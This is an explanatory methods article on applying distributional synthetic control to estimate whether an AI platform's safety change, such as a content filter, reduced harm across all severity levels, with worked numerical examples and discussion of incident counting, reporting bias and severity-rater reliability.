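# Distributional synthetic controls for judging whether an AI platform's safety change reduced harms of every severity

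## The question, and how synthetic control answers it for an average

Distributional synthetic control is a statistical method for estimating how a change affected the whole range of outcomes, not just their average. An analyst takes the one unit that underwent the change (a state, a firm, a website), builds a stand-in for it from similar units that did not, and compares the two distributions of outcomes. Gunsilius (2023) developed the method in *Distributional Synthetic Controls* as an extension of synthetic control, which economists use to estimate a policy's effect on an average. An analyst could in principle use it to estimate how a safety change on an AI platform affected harm. A safety change here means that the operator introduces, alters or removes a safeguard for all users at about the same time.

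Suppose a chatbot company adds a content filter. Its reviewers record incidents, cases in which use of the platform caused or contributed to harm or produced prohibited output, and score the severity of each from 1 to 5. In the month before the filter, there were 900 incidents of severity 1, 90 of severity 3 and 10 of severity 5 per million conversations. In the month after, there were 400, 90 and 20. If we multiply each count by its severity and add the results, the total falls from 1,220 to 770. The company could truthfully announce that total harm fell 37%, even though the number of severity 5 incidents doubled.

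The 37% depends on treating a severity-5 incident as five times as bad as a severity-1 incident. If the worst incidents counted for more than 50 points each, with the other scores unchanged, the same figures would show a rise in total harm. A score of 50 would not be excessive if severity 5 means a death and severity 1 means an offensive joke.

Changes other than the filter may also have affected the figure. The company may have released a better model in the same month. A new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) may have spread among users, or reviewers may have started recording cases they used to let pass. The filter's effect is the difference between 770 and the figure the platform would have had in the same month without the filter. That unobserved figure is the counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison assumes it equals last month's 1,220.

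### A real before-and-after claim

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI had deployed the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a companion safety document. It compared the updated model with the 15 August version.

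The 65–80% range describes live use. OpenAI uses the term "production traffic" for two of the three domains, and for self-harm and suicide it says it observed the 65% figure while rolling out the new model and other safeguards. The company also published results from tests in which automated graders scored the models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each domain. Clinicians also compared the new model's responses with those of the older GPT-4o.

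| Domain | Fall in undesired responses, live use | Compliant responses on the automated test, earlier and new GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Weekly users showing signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% | 0.07% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% | 0.15% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% | 0.15% |

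The columns measure different things. Non-compliant responses in the first domain fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, a drop of 89%, compared with 65% in live use. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, because its staff had picked examples likely to draw a bad response. Every column except the last records only whether a response complied fully with the desired behaviour. A 65% fall in non-compliant responses could hide a rise in the gravest ones, just as 770 hides the 20.

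The last column describes users, regardless of how the model replied to them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, which gave about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million whose conversations indicated suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with potentially heightened attachment to the chatbot.

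OpenAI wrote that these conversations are so rare that a slight change in how they are measured can shift the reported figures considerably. For example, the company estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages would flag about 1,090, and more than nine in ten would be false alarms. If a minor revision raised the false-alarm rate to 0.12%, the detector would flag about 1,290, an 18% increase even though nothing about the users had changed.

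The update probably deserves a good deal of the credit for the 65–80% reduction in bad responses. Only seven weeks separate the two versions, and both were also tested on conversations that a shift in the user population could not affect. The case that the update reduced harm to people is much weaker. OpenAI had also widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks, so the live figures may reflect several changes. Models were improving elsewhere too. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published a test of 77 model variants from several companies, using simulated users in crisis, and found that newer models responded significantly better when the crisis was obvious. Some of the improvement in a before-and-after comparison might therefore have happened without the update.

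Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had released its prevalence figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Tangermann reported in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. Platformer hoped that new data within six months or a year would show whether prevalence had fallen, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million and gave no new prevalence estimate. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), also from OpenAI, reported gains only on internal tests, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. By September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users. A rate per user can change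 simply because the latest 200 million users differ from the first 800 million.

Later documents also show the measure itself changing. In the October addendum, the August model scored 0.874 and the October model 0.933 on a test about self-harm intent. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed both versions at 0.893 in the category of the same name, which erases the improvement. The dates attached to the two models were the same, so presumably the prompts or the grading had changed. Test results can also differ from results in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported a statistically significant decline on simulated self-harm conversations, while online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

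### Taking the comparison from other platforms

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the safeguard from a random group of users and compare them with everyone else in the same weeks. OpenAI runs such experiments, called A/B tests, before a launch. For the GPT-5.1 models, it reported that the estimates had "wide error bars" because undesired responses are so rare and the tests relatively small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a substitute that needs no experiment. Staff took recent conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. This holds the users' side of the conversation fixed, so it leaves out anything users do in response to the new model, such as rephrasing a refused request or giving up. OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased, and that the traffic and the measuring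 pipeline drift over time.

Once a safeguard covers everyone on a platform, no untreated users remain there for comparison, and an outside evaluator could never have run an experiment on the platform. Synthetic control instead compares the platform that made the safety change, called the treated platform, with other platforms that the analyst takes to be unaffected by the change. These other platforms are called donors, and together they form the donor pool. No single donor has to resemble the treated platform, because the analyst looks for a weighted average of donors that does. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of such methods, describes the aim as choosing weights so that the weighted controls match the treated outcomes in the periods before treatment.

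Number the treated platform 1 and the donors 2 to J+1. Let $Y_{jt}$ be platform j's harm per million conversations in month t, and let $T_0$ be the last month before the change. In its simplest form, the classical method chooses the weights that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{t\le T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_jY_{jt}\Big)^2\quad\text{with } w_j\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_j=1.$$

For each later month, the counterfactual is $\sum_j w_jY_{jt}$, which applies the earlier weights to the donors' figures for that month. The estimated effect is the treated platform's actual figure minus that sum.

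An example with two invented donors is enough to show how synthetic control works. The treated platform is the one with the filter, and the example now includes two more months of its history.

| Harm per million conversations | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (filter on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,040 | 900 |
| Donor B | 1,500 | 1,450 | 1,490 | 1,100 |
| 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B | 1,200 | 1,240 | 1,220 | 980 |
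| Treated platform | 1,200 | 1,240 | 1,220 | 770 |

Only weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the first three months exactly. Real data never fit this well. In month 4 both donors improved for reasons unrelated to the filter, and the synthetic platform dropped to 980. The method therefore attributes 210 points of the 450-point fall to the filter, a reduction of 21% rather than the 37% the company had announced.

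The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, which keeps the synthetic platform's level of harm between those of the best and worst donors in every month. If negative weights were allowed, an analyst could match almost any short history by extrapolating beyond what any donor had experienced, and the match would mean little. The constraints also mean that a platform with more harm than every donor has no good synthetic version. With a single donor, the weight has to be one, so that donor's figure becomes the counterfactual however badly the two platforms matched before the safety change.

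Holding the weights fixed keeps the filter's effect out of the comparison. If the analyst had refitted them to month 4, the best fit would have put all the weight on donor A, whose 900 is closest to 770. The estimated effect would have shrunk from 210 to 130 because the weights would have been fitted to the change the analyst was trying to measure.

### From an average to a distribution

Different mixes of severity can produce a total of 980. If it consists of 500 incidents of severity 1, 110 of severity 3 and 30 of severity 5, the filter cut the worst incidents from 30 to 20. If it consists of 750, 60 and 10, the filter doubled them. One could run a separate synthetic control for each severity level, but each would have its own weights. The severity-1 and severity-5 figures would then come from different imaginary platforms, and the figures for all the levels might not combine into a possible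 distribution.

Two functions describe all the severity levels at once, and *disco* (2025), a paper on distributional synthetic control, defines them in the standard way. The distribution function $F(y)=P(Y\le y)$ gives, for each severity level y, the share of cases at or below it. The quantile function $F^{-1}(q)=\inf\{x: q\le F(x)\}$ gives, for each share q, the lowest severity level with at least that share of cases at or below it. The distribution functions for the incidents in the opening example are as follows.

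| Severity | Incidents before | F before | Incidents after | F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.900 | 400 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.990 | 90 | 0.961 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.000 | 20 | 1.000 |

To find a quantile, go down the F column to the first entry that is at least q and read off the severity.

| Share q | Quantile before | Quantile after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 3 |
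| 0.98 | 3 | 5 |

At q = 0.98 the quantile rises from 3 to 5, a deterioration hidden by the fall from 1,220 to 770. Part of this rise comes from counting per incident, since removing 500 mild cases raises the share of severe ones even if their number stays the same. Measuring harm per conversation gives a different picture. The tables also don't show the filter's effect, because they still compare before with after. Estimating that effect requires comparing the right-hand column with the counterfactual distribution, which is the distribution of harm the treated platform would have had without the safety change. Gunsilius estimates this distribution by extending the two-donor example to quantile functions, choosing weights so that an average of the donors' functions replicates the treated unit's.

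Economists have applied the method to other questions. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (2024), for example, used it to study how return-to-office policies affected the distribution of staff tenure at companies. No published study appears to have applied it to an AI platform's safety change. The closest is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), which used synthetic control to study deepfake-pornography sites after regulatory pressure and deplatforming. Its donors were other kinds of content on the same sites. The researchers argued that the shocks should have affected this content differently, but conceded that they could not fully rule out confounding.

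## Which distribution of harm is being compared

The quantile tables above compare incidents only with other incidents, so an improvement can look like a deterioration. In the earlier example, with 900, 90 and 10 incidents per million conversations, this could happen if the filter removed 80% of the severity-1 incidents and did nothing else.

| Per million conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
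| Severity 1 | 900 | 180 |
| Severity 3 | 90 | 90 |
| Severity 5 | 10 | 10 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 280 |
| Total harm | 1,220 | 500 |
| Mean severity per incident | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| 90th percentile of severity among incidents | 1 | 3 |

Total harm falls 59% and nobody is worse off, but the average incident is more severe and the 90th percentile of severity rises from 1 to 3, because the same 100 serious incidents now make up 36% of all incidents instead of 10%. The mistake can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. If a change let through another 1,000 mild incidents per million, mean severity would fall from 1.22 to 1.11, and the company could truthfully say that its average incident had become less serious.

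Even with donors that reproduced the treated platform's counterfactual perfectly, at 900, 90 and 10, the 90th percentile of severity among incidents would still rise by two points. That rise correctly estimates how the mix of incidents changed, but it does not measure whether people suffered less harm. Severity per incident therefore cannot support the causal claim alone.

### Counting the conversations in which nothing happened

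The remedy is to include every conversation and give the harmless ones a severity of 0. Let r be the incident rate, meaning the share of conversations that contain an incident, and let G be the distribution function of severity among incidents. The distribution function F for all conversations then satisfies

$$1-F(y)=r\,\bigl(1-G(y)\bigr)\quad\text{for } y\ge 0.$$

The share of conversations worse than severity y is the incident rate, r, times the share of incidents worse than y. Before the filter, r was 0.001 and 10% of incidents were worse than severity 1, which gives 100 per million conversations. After the filter, r was 0.00028 and 35.7% of incidents were worse than severity 1, which also gives 100 per million. Mean harm per conversation is the incident rate times the mean severity of incidents. It fell from 0.001 × 1.22, or 1,220 points per million conversations, to 0.00028 × 1.79,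 or 500 points per million.

The quantiles look quite different on this basis.

| Severity at the quantile | Range of q before | Range of q after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 0.999 | up to 0.99972 |
| 1 | 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.99972 to 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.9999 to 0.99999 | 0.9999 to 0.99999 |
| 5 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |

The filter lowers the quantile by one point for q between 0.999 and 0.99972 and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. That range is 0.00072 wide, so a one-point drop across it removes 720 points per million conversations, which is exactly the fall in total harm. An analyst who checked only the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th would find zeros before and after and might conclude that the filter was useless. The entire change is in the top 0.1% of conversations, where the data are also sparsest.

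In real data, severe ratings can be so rare that even the 99.9th percentile falls below them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week of December 2025. One scale, from none to severe, measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The models rated 0.076% of conversations severe, or 760 per million. Because the scale measures potential, a conversation can be rated severe without anyone coming to harm. The study found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. Before looking at the results, an evaluator has to decide whether the safety change was supposed to reduce potential or actual distortion.

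Harm can also be counted by user or by message instead of by conversation. In the figures OpenAI published with its October 2025 update, signs of heightened emotional attachment appeared among about twice as many weekly users as signs of psychosis or mania, but in three times as many messages (0.03% against 0.01%). For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit indicators, while the share of messages (0.05%) also includes implicit ones.

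For images and posts, the number of people who see them may matter more than the number that users create. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as views of violating content divided by all views, on the reasoning that a post seen a million times in ten minutes does far more damage than one seen ten times in half an hour. Measuring an image generator's harm per image would miss that difference. The analyst must use the same unit for the treated platform and every donor.

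### Exposure, reporting and harm per use

Most outsiders cannot see a platform's conversations. They see counts of recorded incidents, and such a count is a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded.

The number of recorded harms depends on exposure (the amount of use that could have led to harm), the rate of harm per unit of exposure, and the share of harms that get recorded. A safety change is meant to lower the rate, but the count moves with all three. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both borrow this separation from epidemiology, where a rise in reported cases may mean more disease, more people at risk or more testing.

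Mengesha and colleagues applied it to conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, harm grew by two thirds, while harm per exposed conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

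The estimated numbers of harmful conversations are probably much too high, because the researchers multiplied exposure by rates of undesired responses derived from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult conversations, and applied those rates to every chatbot. The direction of the change is more plausible than the levels, but the researchers' own model gave only a 59% chance that harm per use had fallen while exposure rose.

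Incident databases give a very different picture of the same two years. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, the team found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they counted the people or conversations each entry described, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users showing signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of chatbot personas. A similar database run by the OECD went from 8 matches to 77, but after the team removed duplicates and general trend stories, only one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. An analyst who used any of these series in a synthetic control would be estimating, at least in part, the effect of a safety change on news coverage.

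Driverless cars are a rare case where media-based counts can be checked against a fuller record, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to file their annual mileage. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.123 between the monthly collision reports and the incidents in the AI Incident Database. When they used each source to sort the months into six phases of risk, the two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Raw incident counts were flat, while incidents per million miles fell, though not statistically significantly (p = 0.27). Reports lagged the events by 170 days on average, so a synthetic control that dated incidents by report would count many that happened before a safety change as happening after it.

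Even when under-reporting stays constant over time, it can distort a comparison of quantiles. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when one compares two periods, which is right for counts at a single severity level. But quantiles also depend on how reporting varies with severity. They describe the steps between a harm and its entry in a database: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up and judged in scope. Acute and dramatic events get through these steps more easily than slow or diffuse ones. Suppose a database captures 1% of severity-1 incidents, 10% of severity-3 and 50% of severity-5. Per ten million conversations, it would hold 90, 90 and 50 incidents before the safety filter and 18, 90 and 50 after. The recorded counts still show the 80% fall at severity 1, but the 75th percentile rises from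 3 to 5 among recorded incidents, compared with 1 to 3 among all incidents.

Exposure is also hard to measure because some conversations are riskier than others. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of their three kinds of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If a platform's rate is 0.5% for coding and 4% for everything else, and coding grows from 40% to 60% of conversations, the overall rate falls from 2.6% to 1.9% without any change in safety. An analyst can divide the count of a given harm by the number of conversations in which it could arise, as Mengesha and colleagues did, or compare platforms within each kind of use.

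The filter may also change the denominator, which is the number of conversations. Users who get a refusal often try again in a new conversation, which adds harmless conversations and lowers harm per conversation even if every user eventually gets what they wanted. It therefore makes sense to report harm per user and total harm alongside harm per conversation.

### When the filter changes the record

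A content filter usually blocks some output, flags other conversations for review, and logs what it has done. Blocking is the safety change itself. Flagging and logging, which start on the same day, change what the company knows about harm.

Suppose that before the filter, the company relied on user complaints, which revealed 20% of severity-1 incidents, 50% of severity-3 and 80% of severity-5. The filter blocks 80% of the mildest incidents, and reviewers use its flags to find 90% of the rest.

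| Per million conversations | Actual before | Recorded before | Actual after | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 900 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Severity 3 | 90 | 45 | 90 | 81 |
| Severity 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Total harm | 1,220 | 355 | 500 | 450 |

Actual harm falls 59%, but recorded harm rises 27%. If the company also logs each of the 720 blocked attempts as a severity-1 incident, recorded harm comes to 1,170, more than three times the earlier figure. Donors cannot correct for this because their detection did not change. At best, they show that the treated platform would have recorded 355 under its old system. Even without the logged attempts, the estimate is then an increase of 95 points, although actual harm fell by 720. Removing a filter also removes its flags and log entries, so recorded harm can fall as actual harm rises.

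Company disclosures have these faults. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to give insurers an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Their incident index combined public incidents and lawsuits with disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as account bans, moderation actions and reports of child sexual abuse material. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by more than 80% over the period. But the researchers warn that a company investing more in detection finds more violations, that the criteria for detecting and reporting violations may change, and that the disclosures mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented.

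Some of the researchers' raw figures show how much moderation activity can distort a count of incidents. More than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024 came from one bulk removal of shared links, after the company had dropped the feature that made them discoverable. The researchers excluded this removal. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's consolidated count of notices, moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The similar growth could mean that harm per message barely changed, or that it fell while detection improved, and we can't tell which from the disclosures. The researchers regard the inclusion of prevented harms as a conservative bias, because it inflates the incident count and so understates the decline. That may be fair for a broad trend, but in an evaluation of a filter, prevented harms enter the count just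 as the safety change takes effect and can hide its whole benefit.

Meta's *Content actioned*, which explains how the company counts its enforcement actions, instead excludes anything that Meta blocks before a user can post it. Including these blocks would probably add millions a day to Meta's figures for spam and fake accounts. Either rule is defensible, but there is a problem when the treated platform follows one and a donor follows the other.

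Even two services with the same owner may count differently. When Meta removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post. It counts the same removal on Instagram as one. No constant factor converts one series into the other, because the ratio depends on how many photos people attach.

A much larger discrepancy arose with the tipline of NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and newspapers wrote of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon sent 380,000 of the reports, and OpenAI, the next largest source, sent 75,000. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned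 the training data for its models and reported apparent matches to known images, using a threshold so inclusive that, by its own account, a high percentage were false positives.

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025. Only about 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000.

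A synthetic control with Amazon among the donors would treat 380,000 automated scanning reports as the same outcome as another company's reports about its users. The weights might still fit well for a few months, because an optimiser matches numbers regardless of what they measure. Platforms share an outcome only if each would record the same event at the same severity.

Harm has to be measured separately from enforcement. Facebook estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of content, so the result does not depend on what its filters caught. AI platforms could do the same with conversations drawn at random from before and after the change and rated by one set of rules. With 10 severity-5 incidents per million, a simple random sample would have to be enormous. It is more practical to run one fixed detector over stored conversations from both periods, sample the suspicious ones heavily and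 the rest lightly, and weight each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. The donor platforms would have to run the same detector. Few competitors would volunteer, so a regulator or a trusted third party would probably have to arrange it.

### How reliable is a severity score?

Even with a perfect sample, the severity of each incident must still be scored. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score entries in the AI Incident Database and now covers 1,600 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains, with separate scores for ten types of harm such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, offers the levels only as a relative measure within each type.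 Pooling the types into a single distribution therefore requires a value judgement, for example that a severity-4 financial loss is as bad as a severity-4 injury.

The tracker's developers tested the scoring in a pilot, reported in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and followed the same instructions as the models. They then settled their differences to produce a consensus score, against which the developers compared eight language models. For harm severity, each reviewer gave 100 scores, one for each incident and type of harm. The pilot measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

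$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one rater scored i and the other j, and $E_{ij}$ is the share one would expect if the two scored independently, each with their usual mix of scores. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

The two reviewers' agreement score was 0.31, meaning that their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance alone would have produced. Several models scored higher than 0.31 against the consensus, and the developers concluded that model-based classification can be about as reliable as expert review. That seems generous for severity, because a consensus that two people have discussed should be less noisy than either person's first attempt, and therefore easier to match. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly beat the human score, yet it gave consistent answers on repeated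 runs only 69% of the time across all the pilot's classification tasks. The sample of ten incidents is also very small. The result is best read as a warning about the scale, and it does not settle how the models rank.

The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI had the simpler task of calling each one desirable or undesirable, and they agreed in 71–77% of cases. Mylius reported that earlier spot checks of the MIT tool suggested its severity scores differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

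The MIT AI Risk Initiative also mentions that language models may cluster their ratings in a narrow band of the scale, though its pilot did not measure this. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a medical setting. Models scored 597 clock drawings, used to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5, with about 100 drawings at each level. All three model families avoided the ends of the scale, scoring 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s. GPT-5 still did this after being given thirty scored examples, five per level. The problem did not show in the usual summary statistic, since GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, as often as a specialised vision model that was more accurate overall.

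Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their model's ratings met the common standard of being "within one level". On a four-level scale, though, a rater who always answered "mild" would meet that standard on every conversation that was not severe.

Clustering can hide the effect an evaluator most needs to see. In the opening example, the worst incidents doubled from 10 to 20, and the quantile at q = 0.98 rose from 3 to 5. Suppose a model scores 80% of the severity-5 incidents as 3. The recorded counts, from least to most severe, would then be 900, 98 and 2 before the filter and 400, 106 and 4 after, and the quantile would be 3 both times. The recorded number of severity-5 incidents would still double, but only from 2 to 4.

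Random error causes a different problem, because mild incidents greatly outnumber severe ones. Suppose the filter is the one that removes 80% of severity-1 incidents and nothing else, and raters put 10% of incidents at each level into a neighbouring category by mistake, with errors at severity 3 split evenly between 1 and 5.

| Per million conversations | Actual before | Rated before | Actual after | Rated after |
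|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 900 | 814.5 | 180 | 166.5 |
| Severity 3 | 90 | 172 | 90 | 100 |
| Severity 5 | 10 | 13.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

More than half of the incidents rated 3 before the filter were really mild. The filter removes most of the mild incidents, and most of these rating errors with them, so severity 3 appears to fall by 42% although it did not change. At q = 0.99985 across all conversations, the true quantile is 1 before and after the filter, but the rated quantile drops from 3 to 1. Rating errors can therefore make the filter seem to prevent serious harm even when raters have no stake in the outcome and are equally careless in both periods. Harmless conversations are an even larger source of such errors. If raters gave a 5 to one in 100,000 of them, they would double the recorded number of the worst incidents.

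The error must at least stay the same across platforms and over time, which is hard to ensure when models do the rating. GPT-5 gave a 4 or 5 to 81% of the clock drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5. GPT-5.4, a later version, did so for 45% of the same drawings, with the same instructions. An analyst also cannot simply convert scores from one scale to another, because model judges' scores depend heavily on the range of numbers offered. Fujinuma (2025) found this for two other model families in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The MIT team plans to rescore the entire database when it changes the tracker's model. An evaluator of a safety change should likewise use one version of one rater for every platform and month, with the conversations shuffled and their origin hidden. Having several people score a subsample would then show how often the rater assigns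 each score to conversations at each true level, and the analyst could check whether the estimated effect survives errors of that size. The analyst should also fix the numbers attached to the levels in advance, because quantile averaging does arithmetic on them.

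## How the counterfactual distribution is built

Once all the platforms measure harm in the same way, the analyst can combine the donors' distributions into a counterfactual distribution. Quantile averaging takes the weighted average of the donors' severities at each rank, so the synthetic platform's median severity is the weighted average of the donors' medians. Mixture averaging pools the donors' cases in proportion to their weights, as if one drew 60% of a sample from donor A and 40% from donor B. The same donors can produce very different counterfactuals under the two methods.

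### Averaging at each rank

Gunsilius proposed quantile averaging, and an earlier working paper, Gunsilius (2020), gives the procedure in full. The analyst first computes the quantile function $F_{jt}^{-1}(q)$ of every platform j in every month t. For each month up to $T_0$, the last before the safety change, the analyst then finds the weights that bring the average of the donors' quantile functions as close as possible to the treated platform's:

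$$\hat w_t=\arg\min_{w}\int_0^1\Big(\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_jF_{jt}^{-1}(q)-F_{1t}^{-1}(q)\Big)^2dq\quad\text{with } w_j\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_j=1.$$

Averaging over the months gives a single set of weights, which the analyst applies to the donors' quantile functions after the change:

$$w_j^*=\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t\le T_0}\hat w_{jt},\qquad \hat F_{1t}^{-1}(q)=\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_j^*F_{jt}^{-1}(q)\quad\text{for } t>T_0.$$

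The quantile effect at q is the treated platform's observed quantile minus this counterfactual one.

The square root of the integral is called the 2-Wasserstein distance. When two platforms have the same number of cases, one can compute it by ranking each platform's cases from mildest to worst and pairing those of equal rank. The distance is the square root of the mean squared difference in severity within pairs. It measures how far cases would have to move along the severity scale to turn one distribution into the other. Because the differences are squared, one pair that differs by 4 points counts as much as sixteen pairs that differ by 1.

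Software evaluates the functions at a finite number of ranks, $q_1$ to $q_M$, so the integral becomes a sum:

$$\min_w\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(F_{1t}^{-1}(q_m)-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1}w_jF_{jt}^{-1}(q_m)\Big)^2.$$

This is a least-squares regression, with no intercept, of the treated platform's quantiles on the donors' quantiles. The weights are its coefficients, subject to the same constraints.

In an invented example, three platforms give each user a monthly harm score on an open-ended scale. Each platform's users fall into five equal groups, and everyone in a group has the same score.

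| Harm score | Least harmed fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most harmed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, donor A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Month 1, donor B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| Month 1, treated | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| Month 2, donor A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Month 2, donor B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 20 | 40 |
| Month 2, treated | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 24 |

With two donors, the only unknown is donor A's weight. If T, A and B stand for the three platforms' scores in a given fifth, the regression's solution is

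$$w_A=\frac{\sum (B-T)(B-A)}{\sum (B-A)^2},$$

which is 392/560 = 0.7 in month 1 and 460/575 = 0.8 in month 2. The month 2 fit is exact. In month 1 the synthetic scores are 1.2, 2.4, 5.2, 10.4 and 26, at a 2-Wasserstein distance of about 0.35 points from the real ones. The average weight is 0.75, and the analyst carries it into month 3, when the treated platform switches on its filter.

| Month 3 (filter on) | Least harmed fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most harmed fifth | Mean |
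|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 5.6 |
| Donor B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| 0.75 × A + 0.25 × B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Treated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Quantile effect | −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 | +4 | −1 |

The filter cut average harm by 1 point but raised the score of the most harmed fifth by 4. A before-and-after comparison would have missed the increase, because that fifth scored 24 in both months. Both donors' worst scores, however, fell by 20% in month 3.

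Fitting a single weight to both months at once would have given 0.751, so fitting each month separately, as Gunsilius does, makes no difference here. It would matter if the best fit put all the weight on donor A in one month and all of it on donor B in the next. The average would then give each donor half the weight and might fit neither month, and the analyst would have good reason to doubt that any stable combination of donors resembles the treated platform.

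Ordinary synthetic control needs many months of data from before the change because each month provides only one number to match. Distributional synthetic control matches a whole curve, the quantile function, so it can work with a single month. However, one month is not enough to tell whether the platforms move together over time, which they must do for the weights to remain valid after the change.

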